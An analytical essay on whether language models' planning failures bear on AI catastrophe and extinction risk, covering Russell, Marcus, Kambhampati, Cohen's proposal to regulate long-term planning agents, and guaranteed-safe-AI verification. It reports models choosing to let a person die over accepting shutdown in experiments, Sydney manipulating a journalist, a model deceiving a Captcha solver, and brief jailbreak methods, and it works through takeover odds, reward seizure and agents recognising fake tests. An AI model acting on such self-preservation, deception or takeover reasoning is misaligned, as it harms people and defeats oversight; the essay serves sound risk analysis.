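Russell, who feared an AI takeover, gave the clearest statement that it would require planning. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he told a House of Lords inquiry that long-term planning "seems to be a prerequisite for using intelligence to overcome human resistance", and that language models could not yet do it. He therefore agreed that the models of 2023 could not take over, but he did not accept that this would last, since many research groups were making rapid progress on the problem. Some of his colleagues thought there might be only five years left to work out what to do, and he could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20. He saw the models' limitations as giving people a limited time to prepare.

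Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells language models, gave evidence at the same session. He saw no strong existential risk from language models, at least none that called for a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change, but he acknowledged that other scenarios involved a superintelligence. He also warned that people easily assume a program that converses like a person must reason like one.

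Wooldridge, who advised the same inquiry according to the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), went further in public. He told Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, that nobody need worry about ChatGPT "crawling out of the computer and taking over". He said that looking "under the hood" makes this clear, because people would find a statistical algorithm with no mind behind it. He added that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario for how AI might be an existential risk.

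That last remark is about AI in general, so ChatGPT's inner workings can't support it. The absence of a mind doesn't settle much either, because Omohundro's argument about the chess robot works the same way whether or not the robot has any experiences. Wooldridge has a stronger case about ChatGPT itself, which on its own only produces text when somebody prompts it. On his HowTheLightGetsIn speaker page, *Michael Wooldridge*, he says that "we know of no path" from present technology to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. This claim is more careful because it allows that an undiscovered path may exist.

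Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came to a similar view from outside classical AI. He has long argued that language models cannot plan because they lack a model of the physical world, which is close to what Marcus and Kambhampati say. Hinton and Bengio headed the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, but LeCun did not sign it, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. He was then at Meta, whose AI leaders were reported as calling such fears "ridiculous" in a headline relayed by OODA Loop.

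In January 2026, about a month after leaving Meta, LeCun told a British parliamentary group that it was "very dangerous to extrapolate" from current AI systems. He said future systems will be very different, not just more powerful versions of today's (APPG AI, *AI Horizon Scanning*, 2026). This supports the claim that language models will not grow into something that can take over. But if future systems are very different, the planning failures of language models are poor evidence about whether those systems will be safe.

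Others considered the danger too distant to take priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that harms already under way deserved more weight, and thought that even most signatories of the statement believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a significant scientific advance. Marcus told AFP that he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). A University of Bath post (2025) rejected the threat outright in its headline, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. The post links the fear of extinction to "emergent abilities", skills that models appear to gain without specific training, and says the fear is greatest when those skills include autonomous reasoning and planning.

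Moshe Vardi, a classical researcher at Rice University who has worked on automated reasoning for almost fifty years and signed the 2023 statement, doubted that AI would cause extinction for a reason unrelated to the weaknesses of language models. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he told the podcast host Shapira that he puts the chance of extinction by 2050 below 1 percent, though he said such numbers come out of thin air. He argued that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology get that far out of hand. This argument depends on how people will behave, so it would still apply even if language models learned to plan perfectly. He was much more worried about AI taking office jobs and about the political resentment that would follow.

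### The joke about a rogue GPT-4

The most quotable version of the dismissal came from Kambhampati, as a joke. In his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he recalled that his group's results on renamed problems had come out at the height of what he called "existential risk angst". The group had remarked, tongue-in-cheek by his account, that anyone could stymie a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. He then wrote more seriously that nothing in the group's studies showed GPT-4 to be capable of producing executable plans on its own, but he gave no view in the column on extinction.

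The joke would not work as a safety measure, because a rogue system would have no reason to stop and solve the puzzle. It was also soon out of date, because o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems in September 2024.

Kambhampati had given his considered view years earlier, in 2017, halfway through his term as president of AAAI. When an interviewer asked him about the future of AI, he brought up Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligent machines and said, "I don't take such a pessimistic view," though he wanted people to remain vigilant (ASU News, *ASU professor*). ASU Now's *The pros and cons of AI* (2018) reported his view that arguments about AI as a threat to humankind were far-fetched and drew attention away from the effects of automation. "Far-fetched" is the reporter's word. In his own answers, Kambhampati called intelligence "perhaps the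 ultimate dual use technology" and predicted that everyone would have a personal AI guardian to protect them from other AI.

In the 2018 interview, he listed planning and reasoning among the things AI had made strides in, and thought the next task was to combine them with the field's newer progress in vision and speech. He was talking about AI as a whole, including the planners his own field had built, so his doubts about catastrophe did not rely on machines being unable to plan. He also had these doubts before he tested language models, so they did not depend on those tests.

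After ChatGPT's release, his public worries were about deception. According to ASU Fulton Schools' *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?*, he pointed out that language models can make false information sound credible. He also told ASU that the scary part of deepfakes was "not the long term but the short term", before people stop believing whatever they see. He joined 18 other past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI in a letter that listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, help for bad actors and effects on jobs. The letter does not mention extinction, but signing it doesn't show whether someone thinks extinction is impossible or just outside the letter's subject.

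Some people who expected a catastrophe still thought they had to answer Kambhampati's research. In November 2024, Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, responded to one of Kambhampati's interviews in a three-hour episode of his podcast Doom Debates, *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk*.

### A hundred steps at 99 percent

Even a model that usually gets each step right may fail to complete a long plan. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the plan. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37 percent of the time. (The same arithmetic made Cyc's hundred-step arguments unreliable.) A plan to take control of a country would probably need far more than 100 steps, and at 1,000 steps the chance of success is about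 one in 23,000.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table also shows that if developers cut the error rate to a tenth, the model can complete plans ten times as long with the same chance of success. The argument shows that a model with a fixed error rate will fail at long plans, but it gives no reason to expect the rate to stay fixed.

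A single mistake also rarely ruins a long project, since people fix most of their mistakes along the way. If a model can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, a 1 percent error rate per step falls to 0.01 percent, and the 100-step plan succeeds 99 percent of the time.

Retrying the whole plan also helps. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and a checker that can recognise success can pick it out. For many purposes, then, a reliable checker makes an unreliable planner as good as a reliable one. Kambhampati's group relied on the same fact when it designed LLM-Modulo.

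But real attempts are not independent. In the experiments by Stechly and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 coloured 16 percent of graphs correctly with one attempt. If each of 25 guesses had an independent 16 percent chance of being right, at least one would be right for about 99 percent of the graphs. The actual figure was 44 percent. On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 40 percent of problems with one attempt. At that rate, 25 independent guesses would almost never all fail, but all of GPT-4's guesses failed on 28 percent of the problems. This is probably because some problems were easy for GPT-4 and others nearly hopeless, and more attempts at a nearly hopeless problem achieve little. In the extreme case, a model always solves the same 30 percent of problems and never solves the rest, so ten attempts are no better than one.

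Repeated attempts also help less if a failure can prevent further ones. A program that fails a test can easily be rewritten, but a failed attempt to seize a power grid may alert the people who run it. Suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, and half of all failures lead someone to shut the AI system down permanently. The chance of succeeding within ten attempts then falls from 97 to 46 percent. If one failure in ten leads to a shutdown, the chance is about 80 percent, and if every failure does, it is 30 percent, the same as for a single attempt.

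There may also be no automatic way to check whether a plan will work. Software can test whether a proof is valid or a password works, but no program can determine in advance whether a plan to deceive a government will succeed. A system would have to try the plan to find out. Compounding errors are therefore a real obstacle to a long, secret plan against people who are watching for it, but much less of an obstacle to writing software or breaking into computers, where a system can often make many attempts and get a clear result each time.

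### Can something else do the planning?

Even if language models alone could never plan, systems built around them might, because a language model can call a program that plans. Kambhampati's group had itself shown, with LLM-Modulo, how much an outside program can help.

A sceptic can reply that a planner needs a description of every relevant action and its effects, and nobody has written one for the whole world. Russell explained the difficulty to the Communications and Digital Committee. The Go program AlphaGo outplays people by looking 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot that sends its motors a command every thousandth of a second and looks 70 commands ahead has planned for less than a tenth of a second. People cope by planning in layers. For example, they decide to attend a meeting at the House of Lords before they decide which foot to move first. In 2023, Russell said, researchers did not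 really know how to make machines do this in the real world. He thought solving the problem would make AI far more useful and far more dangerous.

Language models may be able to supply part of what is missing. In his column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compared a language model to "some doddering know-it-all" who could tell a planner almost anything, as long as somebody checked it. Such advice is useful for planning in layers, because the upper layers are mostly standard recipes for breaking a big task into smaller ones. But a planner's guarantees are only as good as the description it receives. LLM-Modulo also still failed on most requests in the travel benchmark. In 2024, tools could make up for a language model's poor planning in small, well-described domains, but there was little evidence they could do so in the open world.

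Misuse does not require a machine that plans by itself, because a terrorist or a hostile government already has a goal and a plan and may only want help with a few difficult steps. Most of the sceptics accepted this. Wooldridge told Evans that people would die because companies were releasing products without proper safeguards, and he feared a "Wild West" in which anyone could get a powerful model with no guardrails. According to the post on the University of Bath blog, the threat of machine-written fake news to democracies "cannot be overstated". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes extinction by a rogue superintelligence as unlikely, but mass death from the misuse of lesser AI as a real possibility.

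The safeguards against misuse were weak. Russell told the Lords that his group and others could get around a model's safety training by putting a string of gibberish in front of a question, or showing the model a picture of the Eiffel Tower with changes too small to see. He also said some American security officials worried about terrorists using these systems to develop biological weapons.

The best reply to the argument from misuse is that a model adds little danger if it only tells criminals what they could have found in a library. At the same hearing, Chris Anley, of the security company NCC Group, said that his firm saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the cyberattacks it dealt with. In the firm's own research, language models made attackers slightly more efficient and slightly more capable. But Lyric Jain, whose company Logically tracks disinformation, said that Russia's online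 campaign during the 2016 American election cost $10 million to $20 million, and that experts believed somebody could repeat it for about $1,000. More people can afford a cheaper campaign, even if it is no more persuasive. If 1,000 groups each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent.

These witnesses' evidence shows why extinction and catastrophe need separate answers, though they were describing the models of 2023 and their evidence does not show how much help later models could give. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement, then explained that he did not believe AI could cause human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, and worth taking seriously without panic (Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*). His position is compatible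 with every step of the argument about planning.

### Snapshots, trends and warnings

Kambhampati's tests measured the models available at the time. The claim that further development along the same lines won't help is a forecast, and people who agree about the test results can disagree widely about it. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, two researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI both started from the fact that models could solve very hard mathematics problems yet fail at simple tasks requiring common-sense planning. Ege Erdil took the failures as a sign of deep gaps and expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while Matthew Barnett expected this in 10 to 15 years.

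A defender of the forecast could point out that scores on renamed problems had stayed close to zero from GPT-3 to the models of mid-2024, while scores on ordinary ones rose. That trend was better evidence than any single failure, but it ended with o1-preview. Kambhampati's group put o1 in a separate category. On that view, the forecast may still hold for language models that only learn to predict text, but it is much less reassuring because companies can switch to a method that works.

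The roboticist Rodney Brooks offered a different reassurance in an essay that predates ChatGPT. He wrote that "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" would come long before truly dangerous ones, and merely annoying machines before those. Schneier quoted the essay and concluded that people would see any new security risks coming. Brooks's argument assumes only that machines' abilities will grow gradually enough for people to respond. It isn't about language models and doesn't depend on machines never being able to plan.

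The renamed problems are a small test of that assumption. The best score on them rose abruptly, from under 5 percent to more than half, with the release of a single model. The test was public and Kambhampati's group reported the change within a week, so people did get a warning, but only about an ability that somebody had thought to measure. A warning also has to lead someone to act, and Brooks gives no reason in his remark to expect that it would.

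### Plans that fail

A failed plan can still do damage. If a hundred-step plan fails at step 60, a system that acts as it goes has already carried out 59 steps. GPT-4's mistakes on Blocksworld problems are harmless because it isn't connected to a robot arm, but the same kind of mistake can hurt people when a system manages medicines or electricity. Blunsom told the Communications and Digital Committee that nobody should use AI to make decisions where a wrong answer has serious consequences for someone's life, and Russell added that OpenAI itself advised against using its models for high-stakes purposes.

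Russell also described ways AI could cause a catastrophe without a takeover or a long-term plan. Researchers had shown in experiments that fairly simple learning programs, competing to sell goods in a market, learn to keep prices far above cost without communicating. He feared that systems in conversation with hundreds of millions of people might gradually shift opinion in a similar way, for example by making Western countries and China more hostile to each other until they went to war without understanding why. The war scenario is speculation, and Russell gave no estimate of how likely it was.

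Sceptics answer that most mistakes stay small. A bad travel plan spoils a holiday, and even the deaths that Wooldridge predicted from bad medical advice would happen one at a time. For a mistake to kill millions, somebody would have to put an unreliable system in charge of something like nuclear weapons, or so many people would have to depend on the same system that its errors affected them all in the same way. This is a fair answer to the claim that unreliability alone makes AI a catastrophic risk. But it assumes that people will refuse to give such systems too much power, and the systems' failures at planning don't guarantee that.

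## How did the same critique support taking catastrophic risk seriously?

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay posted at the end of March 2023, Gary Marcus repeated that language models have little to do with general intelligence, and agreed with Yann LeCun that they are an "off-ramp" on the road to it. He thought they could still do enormous damage, because a system with enough access to the world doesn't need much intelligence to cause harm. Stuart Russell also accepted that language models plan badly, but he was alarmed that companies were working hard to fix this weakness while nobody knew what aims the models had picked up in training.

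### Mediocre AI with access to the world

Marcus called the danger "MAI risk", for mediocre AI: unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other systems. He wrote that the critical variable is power, which often comes down to access. One foolish person with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. His example of growing access was Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool. His argument can be set out in four steps:

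1. Language models make mistakes that nobody can predict or rule out.
2. Companies and governments will use them anyway, on a large scale and in important systems.
3. The damage a mistake can do depends on what the system has access to, more than on how intelligent it is.
4. So an unintelligent system with enough access can cause a catastrophe.

The critics' experiments support the first step in the argument for taking catastrophic risk seriously. In this argument, the failed plans and invented references that others took as a sign of safety are evidence of danger.

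Whether the argument applies to catastrophic risk depends on how catastrophe is defined. Later in 2023, in *p(doom)*, an essay named after the slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity, Marcus suggested defining it as an incident that kills at least one percent of the population, about 80 million people. By his figures, that is about ten times as deadly as Covid-19, which killed about one person in 1,000.

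Scattered mistakes don't add up to 80 million deaths. Suppose a billion people each have ten conversations a day with a chatbot, and one conversation in 100 million leads to a death. That would be 100 deaths a day, or 36,500 a year. This would be a terrible record for any product, but at that rate it would take more than 2,000 years to reach 80 million.

For this reason, Marcus's examples of mass death all involve something that can already kill millions. In the March essay, terrorists using language models, perhaps helped by machine-written propaganda, set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. In the later essay, criminals who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid and the internet, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war. These scenarios are possible, but their likelihood depends mostly on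 how well governments guard their weapons and how calmly they respond to a crisis, and researchers can learn little about either by testing language models. Marcus did not estimate the likelihood, and said the 1 percent he had mentioned on Twitter was only a thought experiment.

His examples also mix the danger of a model making mistakes, as when it runs military strategy (another of his worries), with the danger of a model succeeding at something harmful, as when it helps a terrorist. He pointed out that, according to OpenAI, a model had tricked a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. He also quoted a warning from Europol, the European police agency, that language models make fraudulent emails faster to write and more convincing. In both cases the danger comes from the model's competence. Fraudsters can put up with an unreliable assistant because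 they lose almost nothing when an email fails, but somebody trying to make a pathogen has far less room for error. As models improve, the argument from misuse gets stronger and the argument from unreliability gets weaker, unless people respond by giving the models more responsibility.

The unreliability argument therefore establishes serious harm fairly easily. Whether it also establishes catastrophic harm depends on the second step, which is a prediction about people and institutions.

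### Marcus on extinction, 2023 to 2026

Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023. In June, he told AFP that existential threats might be "overblown" (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction. These positions are consistent because he thought a catastrophe was much more likely than extinction. To cause extinction, an AI would have to kill every person on earth, which is hard to do even on purpose.

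Marcus still refused to put the chance of extinction at zero. In "p(doom)", he admitted that he couldn't think of a convincing scenario, but noted that people had once failed to imagine aircraft and nuclear weapons. He also criticised LeCun's argument that machines would not dominate people because people would set the machines' agenda. Marcus said this assumed the conclusion, since the question is whether people will be able to set that agenda.

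On 15 May 2025, Gary Marcus debated podcast host Liron Shapira about whether the probability of doom was around 50 percent or below 1 percent (Shapira (2025), in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*). Shapira argued that doom was likely, while Marcus argued that extinction was extremely unlikely. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his estimate of the probability of doom to about 3 percent.

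Marcus's main reason for taking catastrophic risk seriously was Elon Musk. At the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July, Musk said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly for humanity, and would at least like to be alive to see it. His company xAI had spent days trying to stop Grok from producing antisemitic and violent text. From xAI's explanation, Marcus inferred that a few tiny changes could have huge, unexpected effects, and that the company was handling safety by trial and error. Musk also had influence over governments, hoped to build billions of robots and wanted military contracts.

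Marcus was no more impressed by the technology than before, writing that Grok was "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination". He had extended his argument about access to a case where one reckless and very powerful person gives a poorly controlled system a great deal of power. But this argument poorly supports his new estimate, which was supposedly of the chance of extinction. The essay ends with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world" and doesn't explain how the last survivors would die.

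According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic broke out after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, and millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher. In September 2026, Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that nobody needed to worry about extinction by 2030. He did not believe that machines were trying to take over, or soon would be, or that they were superintelligent yet, though he presumed they eventually would be. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, he argued, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human being, and he had never seen anyone do so well.

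This is a fair demand, and a missing explanation is a reason to lower one's estimate. But in 2023 he had warned against treating a failure of imagination as evidence of safety, and the warning applies here as well. He also accused "doomers" of making AI companies richer, because investors responded to every warning with more money. That is hard to test, as investors had plenty of commercial reasons to put money into AI. (He included the pause letter among the doomers' publicity successes, though he had signed it himself.)

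Gary Marcus remained alarmed about lesser harms. In October 2026, Moriarty reported Marcus's warning that AI would cost human lives and that neither self-regulation by companies nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough (*AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

### "A piece of the puzzle"

Russell's argument began with weaknesses that Marcus or Kambhampati could have listed. He testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* explains that a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces output, so it cannot deliberate for long and has difficulty making complex plans. It has no memory apart from the text in front of it. It also doesn't seem to consult a consistent model of the world. For example, ChatGPT had told one of his colleagues that an elephant is bigger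 than a cat, and then that neither is bigger than the other.

Russell thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. He listed three missing breakthroughs: a design that guarantees a consistent model of the world, a way of learning that builds on earlier discoveries, and a way to plan and manage activity over long periods. In his spoken statement, published as *AI Regulation* (2023), he told the senators that language models are not AGI "but they are a piece of the puzzle".

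Russell did not find the missing pieces reassuring, because many research groups were looking for them. The Auto-GPT project had already built a program around GPT-4 that carried out multi-step activities without waiting for a person. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that the missing pieces were planning, reasoning and memory, and that his company was working hard on them. Russell reminded the senators that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning, Leo Szilard read about the speech and came up with the idea of the nuclear chain reaction.

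The story shows that an expert can say a technology will never work and be proved wrong overnight, but not how often this happens, and many technologies have remained unachieved for decades. Russell's stronger point was that preparing too early is better than preparing too late, but that depends on what the preparation costs. He estimated that AGI would be worth about 14 quadrillion dollars, so rules that delayed it would be expensive if they proved unnecessary.

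Fourteen months after the hearing, o1-preview got around one of the limits on Russell's list, the fixed number of layers, by writing out its working at length. Russell had expected developers to work around known weaknesses, and here they did, though this doesn't show that the other pieces will come as quickly.

Russell's concern with agents, systems that plan and act in the world, grew over the same period. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, he told a Senate forum in December 2023 that many laboratories were experimenting with agents that used language models as components. The following May, he joined Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in writing in *Science* that companies were shifting their focus to systems that can act and pursue goals on their own, and they listed an irreversible loss of human control among the risks. Another co-author was Sheila McIlraith, a specialist in planning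 and knowledge representation at the University of Toronto.

### Aims learned by imitation

Russell had for years criticised the standard model, in which designers give a machine a goal and risk choosing a bad one, as King Midas did. Russell told the Senate that language models are worse in one respect, because nobody knows what their goals are.

Russell reasoned that people write for a purpose, such as winning an argument, keeping a job or persuading somebody to marry them. They choose their words to serve that purpose, and a language model learns to imitate those choices. A model trained on several languages learns a separate mode for each, and Russell thought it reasonable to expect that it would also learn modes for different purposes. Once something in a conversation triggered such a mode, the model would tend to choose words that achieve its goal. His example was "Sydney", a version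 of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It told the journalist Kevin Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, even though he tried to change the subject to garden rakes.

The argument supports Russell's claim of ignorance better than a claim of danger. He wrote that the goals need not be consistent, and that a model might try to convince one person that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it has one goal that extends into the future. A model whose goal changes with each conversation doesn't have that reason to resist. Russell's modes could lead to a takeover only if a goal persisted, for example because a company built the model into an agent that works on the same project for months.

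By December 2025, Russell had said in pre-trial testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman that there was "qualitative evidence" that AI systems valued their own existence above human lives, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. PC Gamer suggested that he may have meant Anthropic's experiments, in which models let a person suffocate in simulated scenarios instead of accepting a shutdown. Such tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. They also do not show whether models have a lasting aim to survive or are imitating stories about machines that do. An agent connected to real equipment could do the same damage in either case.

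Russell declined to give his own estimate of the risk of extinction. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to estimate it, he answered that people would accept something like one in 100 million per year, comparable to the risk from asteroids, and that nothing in the estimates of company leaders and other experts suggested the risk was anywhere near that low. A 10 percent risk over a decade is about 1 percent per year, a million times the level Russell said people would accept.

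This standard puts the burden of proof on developers, as Russell had asked in December 2023 when comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Ordinary testing could not meet it, because showing with 95 percent confidence that disasters happen less than once in 100 million years would require watching a system run for about 300 million years without one. Either the threshold is unreasonable or developers need some other kind of evidence. Russell did not lower the threshold, and in June 2026 he was still warning that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), a German news report.

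### Should the law target planning?

In April 2024, Russell and four co-authors proposed using the ability to plan to decide which AI systems should be illegal. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, their policy paper in *Science*, argued that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, gave the paper's definition when he interviewed its lead author, Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to be better for a given goal over a long period.

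The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to act in ways that earn rewards. Because people control the reward and can withhold it, a sufficiently capable agent might earn more by taking over the source of the reward and keeping people away from it.

An invented example shows why the length of time matters. Suppose an agent that behaves well earns an average of 0.9 points a day. If it took control of its reward, it would earn nothing for ten days and then one point a day. Good behaviour earns more over 30 days (27 points against 20), but taking control earns more over 1,000 days (990 points against 900). If the attempt could fail and leave the agent with nothing, good behaviour would still be the better choice over 1,000 days unless the attempt had at least about a 91 percent chance of success.

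The same agent would therefore behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough, without any change in its goal. This makes testing very difficult, because an advanced agent might take a real opportunity to escape, while a fake one works as a test only until an agent recognises that it is fake. Cohen told Kraus that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the pretence works, and all of them would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognises the pretence.

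Cohen and colleagues therefore proposed banning the most capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Cohen told Kraus that lawmakers would have to choose practical measures of capability and should relax the ban once somebody learns to build such agents safely. He acknowledged that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but nobody knows how to tell which ones.

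Planning researchers' test results could then help assess risk. A language model that can't plan how to stack blocks is well below the threshold for regulation, and an improvement in planning becomes a reason for concern. Blocksworld, the block-stacking test, would be a crude measure, though, because it supplies the goal and a short list of possible actions, and nobody in it is trying to stop the plan.

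Cohen also disagreed with part of Russell's case against language models. Russell thought that imitating people gave the models unknown and possibly dangerous aims. Cohen told Kraus that we would be "in much better shape" with systems that only imitate, because a better imitator is just more like a human being, and a large group of imitators is like an organisation of people. He described current chatbots as an "unholy hybrid" that gets most of its strength from imitation, with a little reinforcement learning on top.

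If Cohen is right, the way developers overcame the models' weakness at planning is itself a cause for concern. Reasoning models improved because companies used reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers. When the reward depends on a single answer, the horizon is short and Cohen's argument applies only weakly. It would apply much more strongly to agents trained on projects that last for weeks.

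The definition might also miss a language model that had absorbed a long-term goal by accident, because it covers only algorithms designed to pursue such goals. It would not cover the mediocre systems that worried Marcus either. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a position paper that discusses the proposal, would base regulation on how much an agent operates without human involvement. Such a rule could cover an agent that plans badly but has been left in charge of something important.

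### A model, a specification and a verifier

Both critics wanted systems whose behaviour people can check. Marcus wrote in July 2025 that trying to make AI safe through training data alone "is a mess". He did not see how AI could be made safe unless it could represent moral principles and reason about them. He also called for audits, legal liability and international treaties. Russell wanted proof of safety, and told the Senate in 2023 that computers could eventually run only software that came with such a proof, which the hardware would check.

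The fullest account of what such a proof would require is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). Russell and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. They compare current AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood the theory, the rate fell below 0.4 percent. A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

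- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain the description is.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model.
- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their simpler examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification would be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model would describe how the machine turns instructions into DNA. The verifier would prove that no instruction produces a sequence on the list. If a customer ordered several harmless fragments and joined them at home, the proof would still be correct but would not prevent the harm, because the world model covered only the machine.

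The arrangement resembles LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and reliable critics check them. If the verifier can check each output, it doesn't matter how engineers built the system that produces the proposals, and people don't have to understand its neural network or know its aims. That would get around Russell's main worry. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), proposes a related system, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions instead of acting. It could help guard against more dangerous agents.

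Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the possible versions of each component. Verifiers range from level 0, which offers no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. In 2024, reaching those levels took a great deal of expert labour, even for ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of this work. A short, simple program can check the AI's proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI itself.

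### Can anyone write down the world?

Better proofs don't help if the world model or the specification is wrong. Knowledge-representation researchers had known this since at least 1993, when Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits pointed out that every representation is an imperfect stand-in for what it represents.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance of error compounds, as it does in long plans, so the guarantee weakens with every step. For a system that acts once a second for a year, meeting Russell's standard of one in 100 million would require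 an error rate of about 3 in 10 million billion per step. The true risk may be far lower, since a mistake in the model needn't cause harm, but the formula cannot guarantee that.

Their second reply is that the worst scenarios assume an AI can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, which would be possible only if sufficiently accurate models of the world exist. But a verifier needs to understand more than an attacker does, because it has to rule out every route to the attacker's goal and the attacker needs only one. The reply also doesn't address Marcus's scenario, in which a system causes a disaster because it has a poor model of the world.

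The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and a good reason to write the assumptions down. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and people who haven't read them may place too much trust in a proof that depends on them.

The specification may be even harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may work until a powerful system optimises for it and finds ways to score well while still doing harm. Developers could try to learn the specification from human choices, but even unlimited data on those choices usually fits several accounts of what people want.

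The world model must also include people, and nobody can predict them accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. A narrow range will miss some of what people do, but if the range covers everything, hardly any advice would pass, because someone could misuse almost all of it.

In December 2023, Russell asked that developers be required, at a minimum, to prove that their systems will not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Some of these proofs would be harder than others. Engineers can describe copying in terms of files and machines, so a proof is at least conceivable. To prove that a chatbot will never defame anyone, they would need a correct record of what everyone has done. Russell knew that developers would call such requirements too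 hard, and told the senators that this was "no excuse". If no developer can provide the proof, a law that demands it amounts to a ban on general-purpose chatbots, a much larger step than a safety test.

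## How much did the critiques influence other researchers and policymakers?

By 2025, most AI researchers who answered surveys agreed with the critics that current methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. This doesn't show that the critics had persuaded them, because someone can doubt language models without having read about a planning test. It would be better evidence of influence if a researcher or official cited a critic's result or changed a recommendation because of one. Some evidence of this kind exists, but little of it involves the planning tests.

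### The AAAI survey

Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers in writing a report on the future of the field. Kambhampati co-chaired the chapter on reasoning and Russell the one on ethics and safety. Brooks, Etzioni, Horvitz, Selman and Wooldridge were also on the panel. AAAI also surveyed other researchers, and 475 people responded. About 67 percent of them worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

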